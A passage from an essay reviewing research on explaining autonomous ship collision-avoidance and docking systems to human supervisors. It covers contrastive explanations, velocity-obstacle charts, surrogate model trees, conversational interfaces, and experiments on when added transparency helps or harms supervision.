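The software produces the explanation after the planner has chosen a manoeuvre, but it uses the same costs that determined the choice, so the explanation is useful for finding faults. If the screen shows a CPA of 1.5 nautical miles and the navigator's own radar plot shows 0.3, the planner may be working from bad data. The explanation cannot reveal a vessel that the sensors have missed, because that vessel adds nothing to the cost of any track.

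### What four officers thought of it

The four deck officers in the study held, or had held, management-level certificates. After the four encounters, they rated the explanations on six scales from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. They were positive about the explanations in general, found them useful for understanding the planner's reasoning, and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less certain that the explanations contained enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre, as a supervisor must. Jose and colleagues suggest that the officers missed their usual chart and radar tools and a camera picture.

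In the head-on encounter where three officers wanted to talk to the other crews, the fourth accepted the proposal and found the comparison with the alternative helpful. The planner can score the rule-breaking manoeuvre the other three had in mind, but it will add the penalty for breaking the rule even if the crews have agreed on the manoeuvre by radio, because its scoring doesn't take such conversations into account.

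One officer thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. But Jose and colleagues interpret the ratings on this point as a sign of higher workload, even though the question was about the ability to react quickly and the study measured neither workload nor reaction time.

Three of the officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. Participants also asked for alternatives with a different CPA or time until the CPA. One considered including slower speeds a waste of space, since ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. Another expected comparisons to be more valuable on large ships, which respond slowly. This is plausible, because their officers have less chance to undo a bad choice.

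Every officer in the study saw explanations in every encounter, so the acceptances cannot show whether an explanation changed anyone's decision. Jose and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations are "effective and satisfactory". The ratings support "satisfactory" for four people, though the researchers acknowledge that these people may have liked the explanations partly because they were new. To show that the explanations are effective, a study would need a group without them and some encounters in which the planner was wrong.

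### A chart of safe courses and speeds

A display can also show all the alternatives at once. *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a chart on which every point is a manoeuvre. The horizontal axis is the change in heading or course, and the vertical axis is the change in speed. The software colours dangerous manoeuvres red, leaves safe ones blank and marks its own suggestion with an asterisk.

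The red area is called a velocity obstacle. For each combination of course and speed, the software predicts whether the ship would be inside a safety zone around another vessel at any future moment. If it would, the combination is red.

Suppose the safety zone in the crossing has a radius of one nautical mile. At the present speed, the tanker would make any course within about 20 degrees of the present one red. Slowing to 8 knots without changing course would be in the blank area. The 40-degree turn would clear the tanker, but the fishing boat would add a red patch there. The navigator could see from this patch why the ship cannot turn yet, which Jose and colleagues' comparison would not explain.

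The navigator can also correct the software without taking over the steering. If the navigator selects a blank point, the ship carries out that manoeuvre. Selecting a red point sounds an alarm. If the navigator does nothing, the ship follows the asterisk.

That default is risky because the software does not account for the COLREGs. Huang and colleagues leave the rules to the operator because they think people interpret them better. The software searches for a safe manoeuvre close to the present course and speed, favouring changes of course over changes of speed. In the crossing, it would rate 20-degree turns to port and starboard equally for avoiding the tanker. The fishing boat on the starboard side could then lead it to choose port, taking the ship across the tanker's bow.

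Something similar happened in one of Huang and colleagues' simulations. The ship had to give way, but the software suggested a turn to port. When the researchers entered a starboard turn instead, the software kept to it, because a port turn was no longer the best option from the new course. An operator watching another ship would have missed the chance to correct it. The researchers expect operators to monitor the system all the time, but Bainbridge thought people could not keep up that kind of monitoring.

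The chart comes directly from the planner, which uses the same red area to rule out manoeuvres. However, to find its suggestion quickly, the planner replaces the edge of the red area with a straight line, which also rules out some safe manoeuvres. It may therefore find no solution while the chart still has blank space. The supervisor can then use the chart to choose a safe manoeuvre that the planner ruled out.

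A blank point on the chart is safe only while the other ship keeps its predicted course and speed. The simulations used a safety distance of 0.2 nautical miles, and the chart does not distinguish a manoeuvre that just clears this distance from one that clears it by a mile. Jose and colleagues' short text does give the distance.

Huang and colleagues also calculate how much room for manoeuvre remains, using a measure that reaches 1 when the software can find no safe option. They suggest that operators could postpone the manoeuvre until then. Waiting that long would leave no margin for error and conflict with the COLREGs' call for early action. The measure would be more useful as a countdown that shows navigators how fast their options are disappearing. The tests were computer simulations without navigators, so they do not show whether people can read the chart correctly under pressure.

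### Explaining a controller that learned by practice

Both of these planners use quantities that an engineer chose and can name, but a neural network that learned to steer by trial and error has no such set of quantities. Ranjan and Musharraf (2025) say these models are difficult to interpret because they have many parameters and interconnections.

In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) tried to explain a network that docks a simulated vessel in Trondheim harbour. The network learned from about 6 million practice steps, with rewards for approaching the berth and penalties for getting close to obstacles. It takes nine inputs, including the vessel's speed and its distance from the berth and the nearest obstacle, and sets the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them. It does not compare the costs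 of several tracks, so its choice of manoeuvre cannot be explained by the difference between those costs.

The researchers therefore built a second, simpler model that imitates the network. This "linear model tree" sorts each situation through a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether an obstacle is closer than a certain distance. The series ends at one of 681 simple formulas, each of which multiplies the inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. While the network steers, the tree receives the same inputs and calculates how much each one contributed to its own answer. If input *f* has the value *x<sub>f</sub>* and the weight *a<sub>f</sub>*, its share is

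*I<sub>f</sub>* = *a<sub>f</sub>x<sub>f</sub>* / Σ|*a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*|

Suppose the distance to the berth contributes 30 kilonewtons of forward thrust, the nearby quay subtracts 15 and the vessel's present speed subtracts 5. The tree's output is then 10 kilonewtons forward, and the shares are 60, −30 and −10 per cent. An operator would find this sensible, because the berth is still some way off and the quay is a reason for caution.

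But this explains the tree's output, not the network's. For the two main thrusters, the tree's force differed from the network's by 14 to 16 kilonewtons on average, or 8 to 9 per cent of the available range. The network could be commanding reverse thrust while the display shows reasons for going forward. The errors were usually largest at the start of a run, when the vessel was far from the harbour.

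A supervisor cannot use a reconstructed explanation as they would one taken directly from the planner. If the explanation looks wrong, the tree may be at fault, and the supervisor may stop a good docking. If it looks right, the network may still be basing its commands on something else. The software could compare the two models' commands and withhold the explanation when they differ too much. This would catch the reverse-thrust case but not every error, because different calculations can produce the same thrust.

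The tree is also too big to learn as a whole. An operator could follow the path to a single answer, which passes through 5 to 15 conditions, but could not keep all 681 formulas in mind. In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) presented a later, more accurate version of the tree and designed separate displays for developers and seafarers. The two groups differ in what they know, the risk they attach to the network's decisions and how quickly they have to judge them.

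Even if the imitation were perfect, the shares would explain only the thrust at one moment. Most supervisors have broader questions, and a seafarer is more likely to ask why the vessel is approaching the berth from this side. The shares are more useful to an engineer who wants to find out which inputs the network depends on.

### Asking the ship

A conversational interface lets the operator ask in ordinary words why the system chose a manoeuvre. *MIRIAM* (2018) combines a chatbot with a control station for uncrewed air and sea vehicles, so that operators can discuss events while watching them on screen. In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) aimed to improve operators' situation awareness with a similar interface. For *Exploring interaction with remote autonomous systems*, twelve marine scientists and engineers tried a prototype, which helped the researchers work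 out what topics such a system should cover and in what style.

Later work at NTNU was meant for people outside the control room. In *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces*, Hodne and Skåden (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to answer radio questions from other ships and from traffic services on shore. They gave the model guidelines for maritime radio and a written description of the ship's surroundings. Nine ship officers and traffic service operators tested the prototype, and the results suggested that they could gain a sense of situation awareness from talking to it.

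That sense can be mistaken. In *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, Hodne, Skåden and colleagues (2024) tested a working prototype in a ship simulator. Its answers were coherent, but some were wrong because the prototype had no connection to an autonomy system. Participants trusted it less than a human officer, partly for this reason and partly because its voice lacked intonation and it seemed unable to collaborate.

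Their caution was justified, because the prototype had no access to the planned track. If the tanker's officer asked whether the cargo ship would pass behind, it could still give a fluent answer. It had even less information than the docking tree, which receives the same inputs as the network and learned to copy the network's commands. A supervisor who relied on the prototype's answers would learn only what a ship in that situation might plausibly do.

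Newer systems are moving from simulators to sea trials. SWZ Maritime's *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels* (2025) describes trials near Plymouth and Portsmouth where Marine AI is developing language-model software that lets uncrewed vessels talk to other vessels as a human operator would. These conversations could help with the problem that made three of the officers in Jose and colleagues' study take over, provided the planner can act on what the vessels agree.

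*Navigation-GPT* (2025) gives the language model a larger role. The model is the system's control centre and recommends manoeuvres under the COLREGs itself. Its explanation may still be unconnected to how it chose the manoeuvre, even though the same model produces both, because the explanation is more generated text and not a record of the calculation behind the recommendation. The model could cite the right rule for a turn that it recommended for some other reason.

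It would be safer to let a conventional planner choose the manoeuvre and use the language model only as a translator. Jose and colleagues mention conversational AI as a way for supervisors to ask about other manoeuvres. If the navigator asked why the ship was not turning now, the language model would convert the question into a track, the planner would score it, and the reply would give the distance to the fishing boat. The language model could still produce the wrong track or misreport the result. The navigator could spot these errors if the display drew the track on the chart and showed the planner's own figures beside the reply.

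The planner also has to be able to score the track in question. Jose and colleagues' planner builds each candidate track from a change of course or speed that starts immediately, so it could compare turning now with holding the present course, but not a turn in five minutes with one in seven.

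## When does more information make supervision worse?

Even an accurate explanation can make supervision worse, because a supervisor who is reading it is not watching the traffic. It can also make a bad plan easier to accept. Reviews of the experiments mostly find that operators do better when they can see an agent's reasons, but the results conflict on whether adding information beyond those reasons helps.

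### What the reviews found

Bhaskara's 2017 review of five studies compared trust, usability, performance, response time, situation awareness and workload. Showing reasons generally improved performance. Adding forecasts or uncertainty sometimes improved it further, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made it worse. In one study, participants planned a route for a team of soldiers and a robot. They used less fuel when the display included reasons, but the saving was smaller when it also predicted resource use.

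Two more reviews followed in 2020. Each covered five studies, and two studies appeared in both. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, but that more transparency did not consistently improve results. In *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020) judged most attempts to validate the models incomplete or inconclusive, partly because experimenters had interpreted the levels of the SAT model differently.

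The largest of these reviews, by van de Merwe and colleagues, appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2024. They screened 1,575 papers, kept 17 and grouped them by what the participants had to do:

| Participants' task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the agent's proposals | 6 | Measured in only one, with mixed results | No change | Mostly better decisions, mixed response times |
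| Supervise and step in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Usually lower, higher in one study | Usually better, worse in one nuclear-plant experiment |
| Only watch | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | No effect in the one study that measured it |

Some of the conflict comes from how researchers measured the outcomes. In one experiment, participants showed better awareness on a knowledge test but not in their own ratings. Counting studies also gives small experiments the same weight as large ones, and the 17 experiments had between 10 and 176 participants. In 12 of them, the participants were not experts in the job.

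*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) avoids some of these problems by pooling the numerical results of six experiments from one research group, all with nearly the same vehicle-selection task. The pooled results confirm the pattern of the group's earlier experiments, in which fuller displays helped people accept good plans but not reject bad ones. They are more precise than those of any single experiment, but they apply mainly to students doing that one task.

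Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and found none in which transparency made decisions less accurate. But their review does not include two convoy experiments with the route-planning agent RoboLeader, in which showing operators more of the agent's reasoning made their decisions worse.

### Fog on the convoy's route

Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, tested whether seeing an agent's reasons stops operators from accepting its mistakes. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of one aerial and two ground vehicles as it followed a planned route through a city. The agent, RoboLeader, suggested changes to the route, and the participant accepted or rejected each one. Participants also answered messages from a commander and searched the vehicles' camera images for threats.

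RoboLeader made six suggestions per mission, two of them wrong. Participants could catch its errors because the commander sometimes gave them newer information than RoboLeader had. For example, if the commander has just reported that the fog has cleared, an operator who sees that RoboLeader based its suggestion on fog can reject it.

Each participant received one of three kinds of message. In the first experiment, which had 60 participants, the map showed events only on the current route. In the second, it also showed events on the suggested alternative route.

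| What the message contained | Events shown on current route only | Events shown on both routes |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | More wrong suggestions accepted | Little difference from giving a reason |
| The recommendation and a reason, such as dense fog | Fewest wrong suggestions accepted | Little difference from giving no reason |
| The recommendation, the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour | More wrong suggestions accepted than with the reason alone | Worse performance and faster decisions |

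In the first experiment, adding the report's age cancelled the benefit of the reason. Participants given the recommendation, the reason and the report's age accepted slightly fewer wrong suggestions than those given only the recommendation, but Bhaskara notes that this difference was not significant. Reasons did not slow decisions or raise workload. In the second experiment, where participants could already compare the routes themselves, a reason alone did little to reduce complacency.

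Wright attributes the harm to the ambiguity of an old report. The third message was therefore harder to interpret than the second, as well as longer, so the experiments cannot show that the amount of information caused the problem. A clearer third item, such as when the fog should lift, might have helped. The result still suggests that showing a UAV operator the age of a wind forecast could do harm. Marking the aircraft that could not return if the wind had strengthened would be more useful than showing the age alone.

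People can also accept a wrong suggestion for different reasons. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) concluded from eye movements and responses that participants who weren't shown the agent's reasoning were probably complacent, while those given the most information were more likely overwhelmed. Designers therefore need to prompt complacent operators to check suggestions and give overwhelmed operators less information to check.

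Wright also dismissed three volunteers from the first experiment because they fell asleep. Excluding them made sense for comparing messages, but the remaining participants were more alert than the operators a company has most reason to worry about.

### Four ways a display can do harm

In one study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, more text from a robot on a track increased the workload of the participants supervising it. At 240 words a minute, a typical adult reading speed, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read. That hardly matters when two ships are twenty minutes apart, but some participants in the canal-ferry experiment had only 20 seconds to take over.

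Extra displays can also draw attention away from the main task. Skraaning and Jamieson tested this with licensed nuclear-plant operators in three experiments, which van de Merwe and colleagues describe. In the first two, much of the information about the automation appeared beside the plant components it concerned, and operators reported lower workload, responded faster and noticed more deviations. In the third, an agent started up the whole plant while two separate displays showed its activities. Operators noticed fewer deviations and did fewer checks with those displays than without them.

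Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not monitor both plant and agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention. The third experiment also used a different kind of automation, so the placement of the information may not fully explain the result. On a ship, a navigator reading the system's reasons on a panel beside the radar could similarly miss a yacht that appears on the radar.

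A true reason can also persuade an operator to accept a bad plan. Suppose RoboLeader recommends a side street because of fog on the main road. The operator finds the fog on the map and accepts, but misses a roadblock on the side street because they checked only the reason and not the plan itself. This may partly explain why fuller displays in the pooled experiments made people more inclined to agree without helping them reject more bad plans. The ship planner that always gives the chosen track's greatest advantage encourages the same mistake.

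The fourth danger is false assurance when the agent has missed an object. Suppose the cargo ship from the earlier crossing has turned 40 degrees to starboard to pass behind the tanker. A 10-metre fibreglass yacht, becalmed and without AIS, is two nautical miles ahead on the new track. The software cannot distinguish the yacht's weak radar echo from those of the waves. At 12 knots, the ship will reach the yacht in ten minutes.

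The software has detected a tanker but not a yacht. The display accurately marks the tanker, shows a safe passing distance, and draws the planned track through water that looks empty. The explanation correctly gives the distance to the tanker as the reason for the turn. No uncertainty mark appears beside the yacht, because the software has no object to mark. Each extra item makes the picture look more complete, but none of them reveals the yacht.

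How far the empty track should reassure the navigator depends on how often the software misses vessels. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a vessel lies on the track, and the software detects 99 per cent of vessels. If the display shows nothing there, the chance of an undetected vessel is

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95) ≈ 0.05 per cent

If the likely vessel is a small yacht and the software detects only 70 per cent of small yachts in these waves, the chance rises to about 1.6 per cent, roughly thirty times as high, but the screen would look the same in both cases.

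### Remedies and their costs

Designers can reduce reading and clutter by showing reasons only on request. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested this in two experiments with 161 students, who chose vehicles with the help of an agent that was right 80 per cent of the time. When students could choose between a simpler and a fuller display, they chose the fuller one on 41 per cent of missions, and a fifth of them never chose it. Overall, they were no more accurate with the choice than with either display all the time. But the fuller display brought no clear overall gain in accuracy here even when it was always on, so offering it as a choice was unlikely to help.

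In the first experiment, students asked for more information when a mission looked difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of a cash bonus. But an agent can also be wrong on a mission that looks easy, and the navigator approaching the yacht has no reason to ask for an explanation.

The software could also adjust the display. Zhang and colleagues propose a framework that estimates the operator's mental state in real time and uses the estimate to decide what to explain and when. Such a display would have to respond to boredom as well as overload. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes research in which people made more errors when they had either too little or too much to do.

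Zhang and colleagues' framework is a proposal, and it would not be easy to build because the links between an operator's state and performance are not stable. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* studied people who had to resume a task that automation had been doing. With more extensive automation, people with a higher workload were less accurate after taking over, and more engaged people responded faster. But the study did not reproduce earlier findings that trust and fatigue affected response times. A display that adapted to trust or fatigue might therefore remove information at the wrong moment. Even a correct adjustment makes supervision harder if the operator has to search for an item that has moved or disappeared.

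A display could instead adapt to the complexity of the traffic, which wouldn't require measuring the operator. But the software would judge complexity from the vessels it had detected. If it had missed a yacht, it might classify the encounter as simple and hide details that could help the navigator find the mistake.

Experiments on displaying an agent's uncertainty have had mixed results. Bhaskara reports that in Mercado and colleagues' vehicle experiment, participants rejected 67 per cent of bad plans when they saw the agent's reasons and 81 per cent when the display also included uncertainty. In another study, participants monitored a robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. Predictions improved their awareness, but when the display also marked uncertainty, awareness was no longer significantly better than with a simpler display. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found that a confidence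 rating for each recommendation did not help, even though the ratings accurately reflected how hard the problems were.

Uncertainty marks add symbols to the screen, and a mark attached to a detected object cannot warn the navigator about a yacht that the software has missed. A designer could instead shade the parts of the sea where waves might hide a small boat. This would show the navigator where the sensors might miss a boat, even if the software had detected nothing there. But if half the screen were shaded on every windy day, navigators would probably learn to ignore the shading.

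An independent view of the surroundings gives operators something to compare with the agent's account. Wright's experiments offer some support for this. Participants who could see events on both routes rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions, regardless of how much of its reasoning they saw. They also trusted the agent less and found it less usable. Operators who reject more suggestions overall can end up rejecting good ones as well as bad ones.

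On the cargo ship, the independent view could be a camera picture without the software's marks. If the camera spreads a 60-degree view across 1,920 pixels, the yacht seen side-on is about five pixels wide at 2 nautical miles and ten at 1 mile, when five minutes remain. The navigator would have to be looking at the right part of the picture, and zooming in would show less of the sea. Zhang and colleagues mention small UAVs that could scan ahead of the ship. A UAV could provide a closer view of the yacht, but the operator would then have another vehicle to supervise.

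Training can teach operators what the display leaves out. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, instructions that explained simple features of the aid's algorithm substantially improved how well people and the aid performed together. Practice may also help. In the second experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, the fuller display helped students distinguish good plans from bad in the last set of missions but not in the first.

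A navigator who has watched small boats disappear among waves in a simulator has good reason to doubt an empty track. But this training takes time, and the company must repeat it when an update changes what the software can detect. The training also does not keep a navigator alert through a quiet night.

### If nobody is paying attention

All these remedies still rely on the supervisor to notice something or act on it. People are poor at monitoring for rare failures, and better software makes failures rarer. Van de Merwe and colleagues discuss the hope that transparency could be a "free lunch", easing the automation conundrum without giving up the benefits of automation. Their review offers little support for this when the supervisor has little to do but watch. Of the six studies in which participants only watched, one measured performance, and transparency had no effect on it.

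The stronger objection is therefore that designers should make safety depend less on the supervisor. A ship that slows or stops safely when its radar fails does not need a navigator to notice the failure within seconds. The IMO's Code already provides for such fallback states. Improving them may prevent more accidents than adding another panel to the display.

Defenders of transparency can reply that displays and fallback states deal with different failures. Suppose a ship's software detects 80 of every 100 dangerous failures, such as a lost link or a broken sensor, and its fallback states deal safely with 76 of them. That is far more than a display is likely to prevent. But of the 24 that remain, 20 trigger no fallback because the software doesn't detect them. These might include a misread course or a turn that is too small. A supervisor who can see the ship's plan and compare it with the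 traffic may catch some of them.

A fallback can also fail if its designers assumed that something else would still be working. The Predator B's lost-link procedure, for example, did not remove the need to know why the engine had stopped.

The objection makes a convincing case for beginning with fallbacks, since they work even when the supervisor is asleep. But the reply is convincing about failures that the supervisor can see and the software cannot detect. The yacht may fit neither case, because it triggers no fallback and appears as only a few pixels on the navigator's screen. A second detector with a different kind of sensor might find it. The ship could also slow down whenever waves might hide small boats. The COLREGs already list the possibility that radar will miss small vessels as a factor in determining a safe speed. Slowing from 12 knots to 6 would give the yacht's crew twenty minutes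 instead of ten to start the engine or radio the ship.
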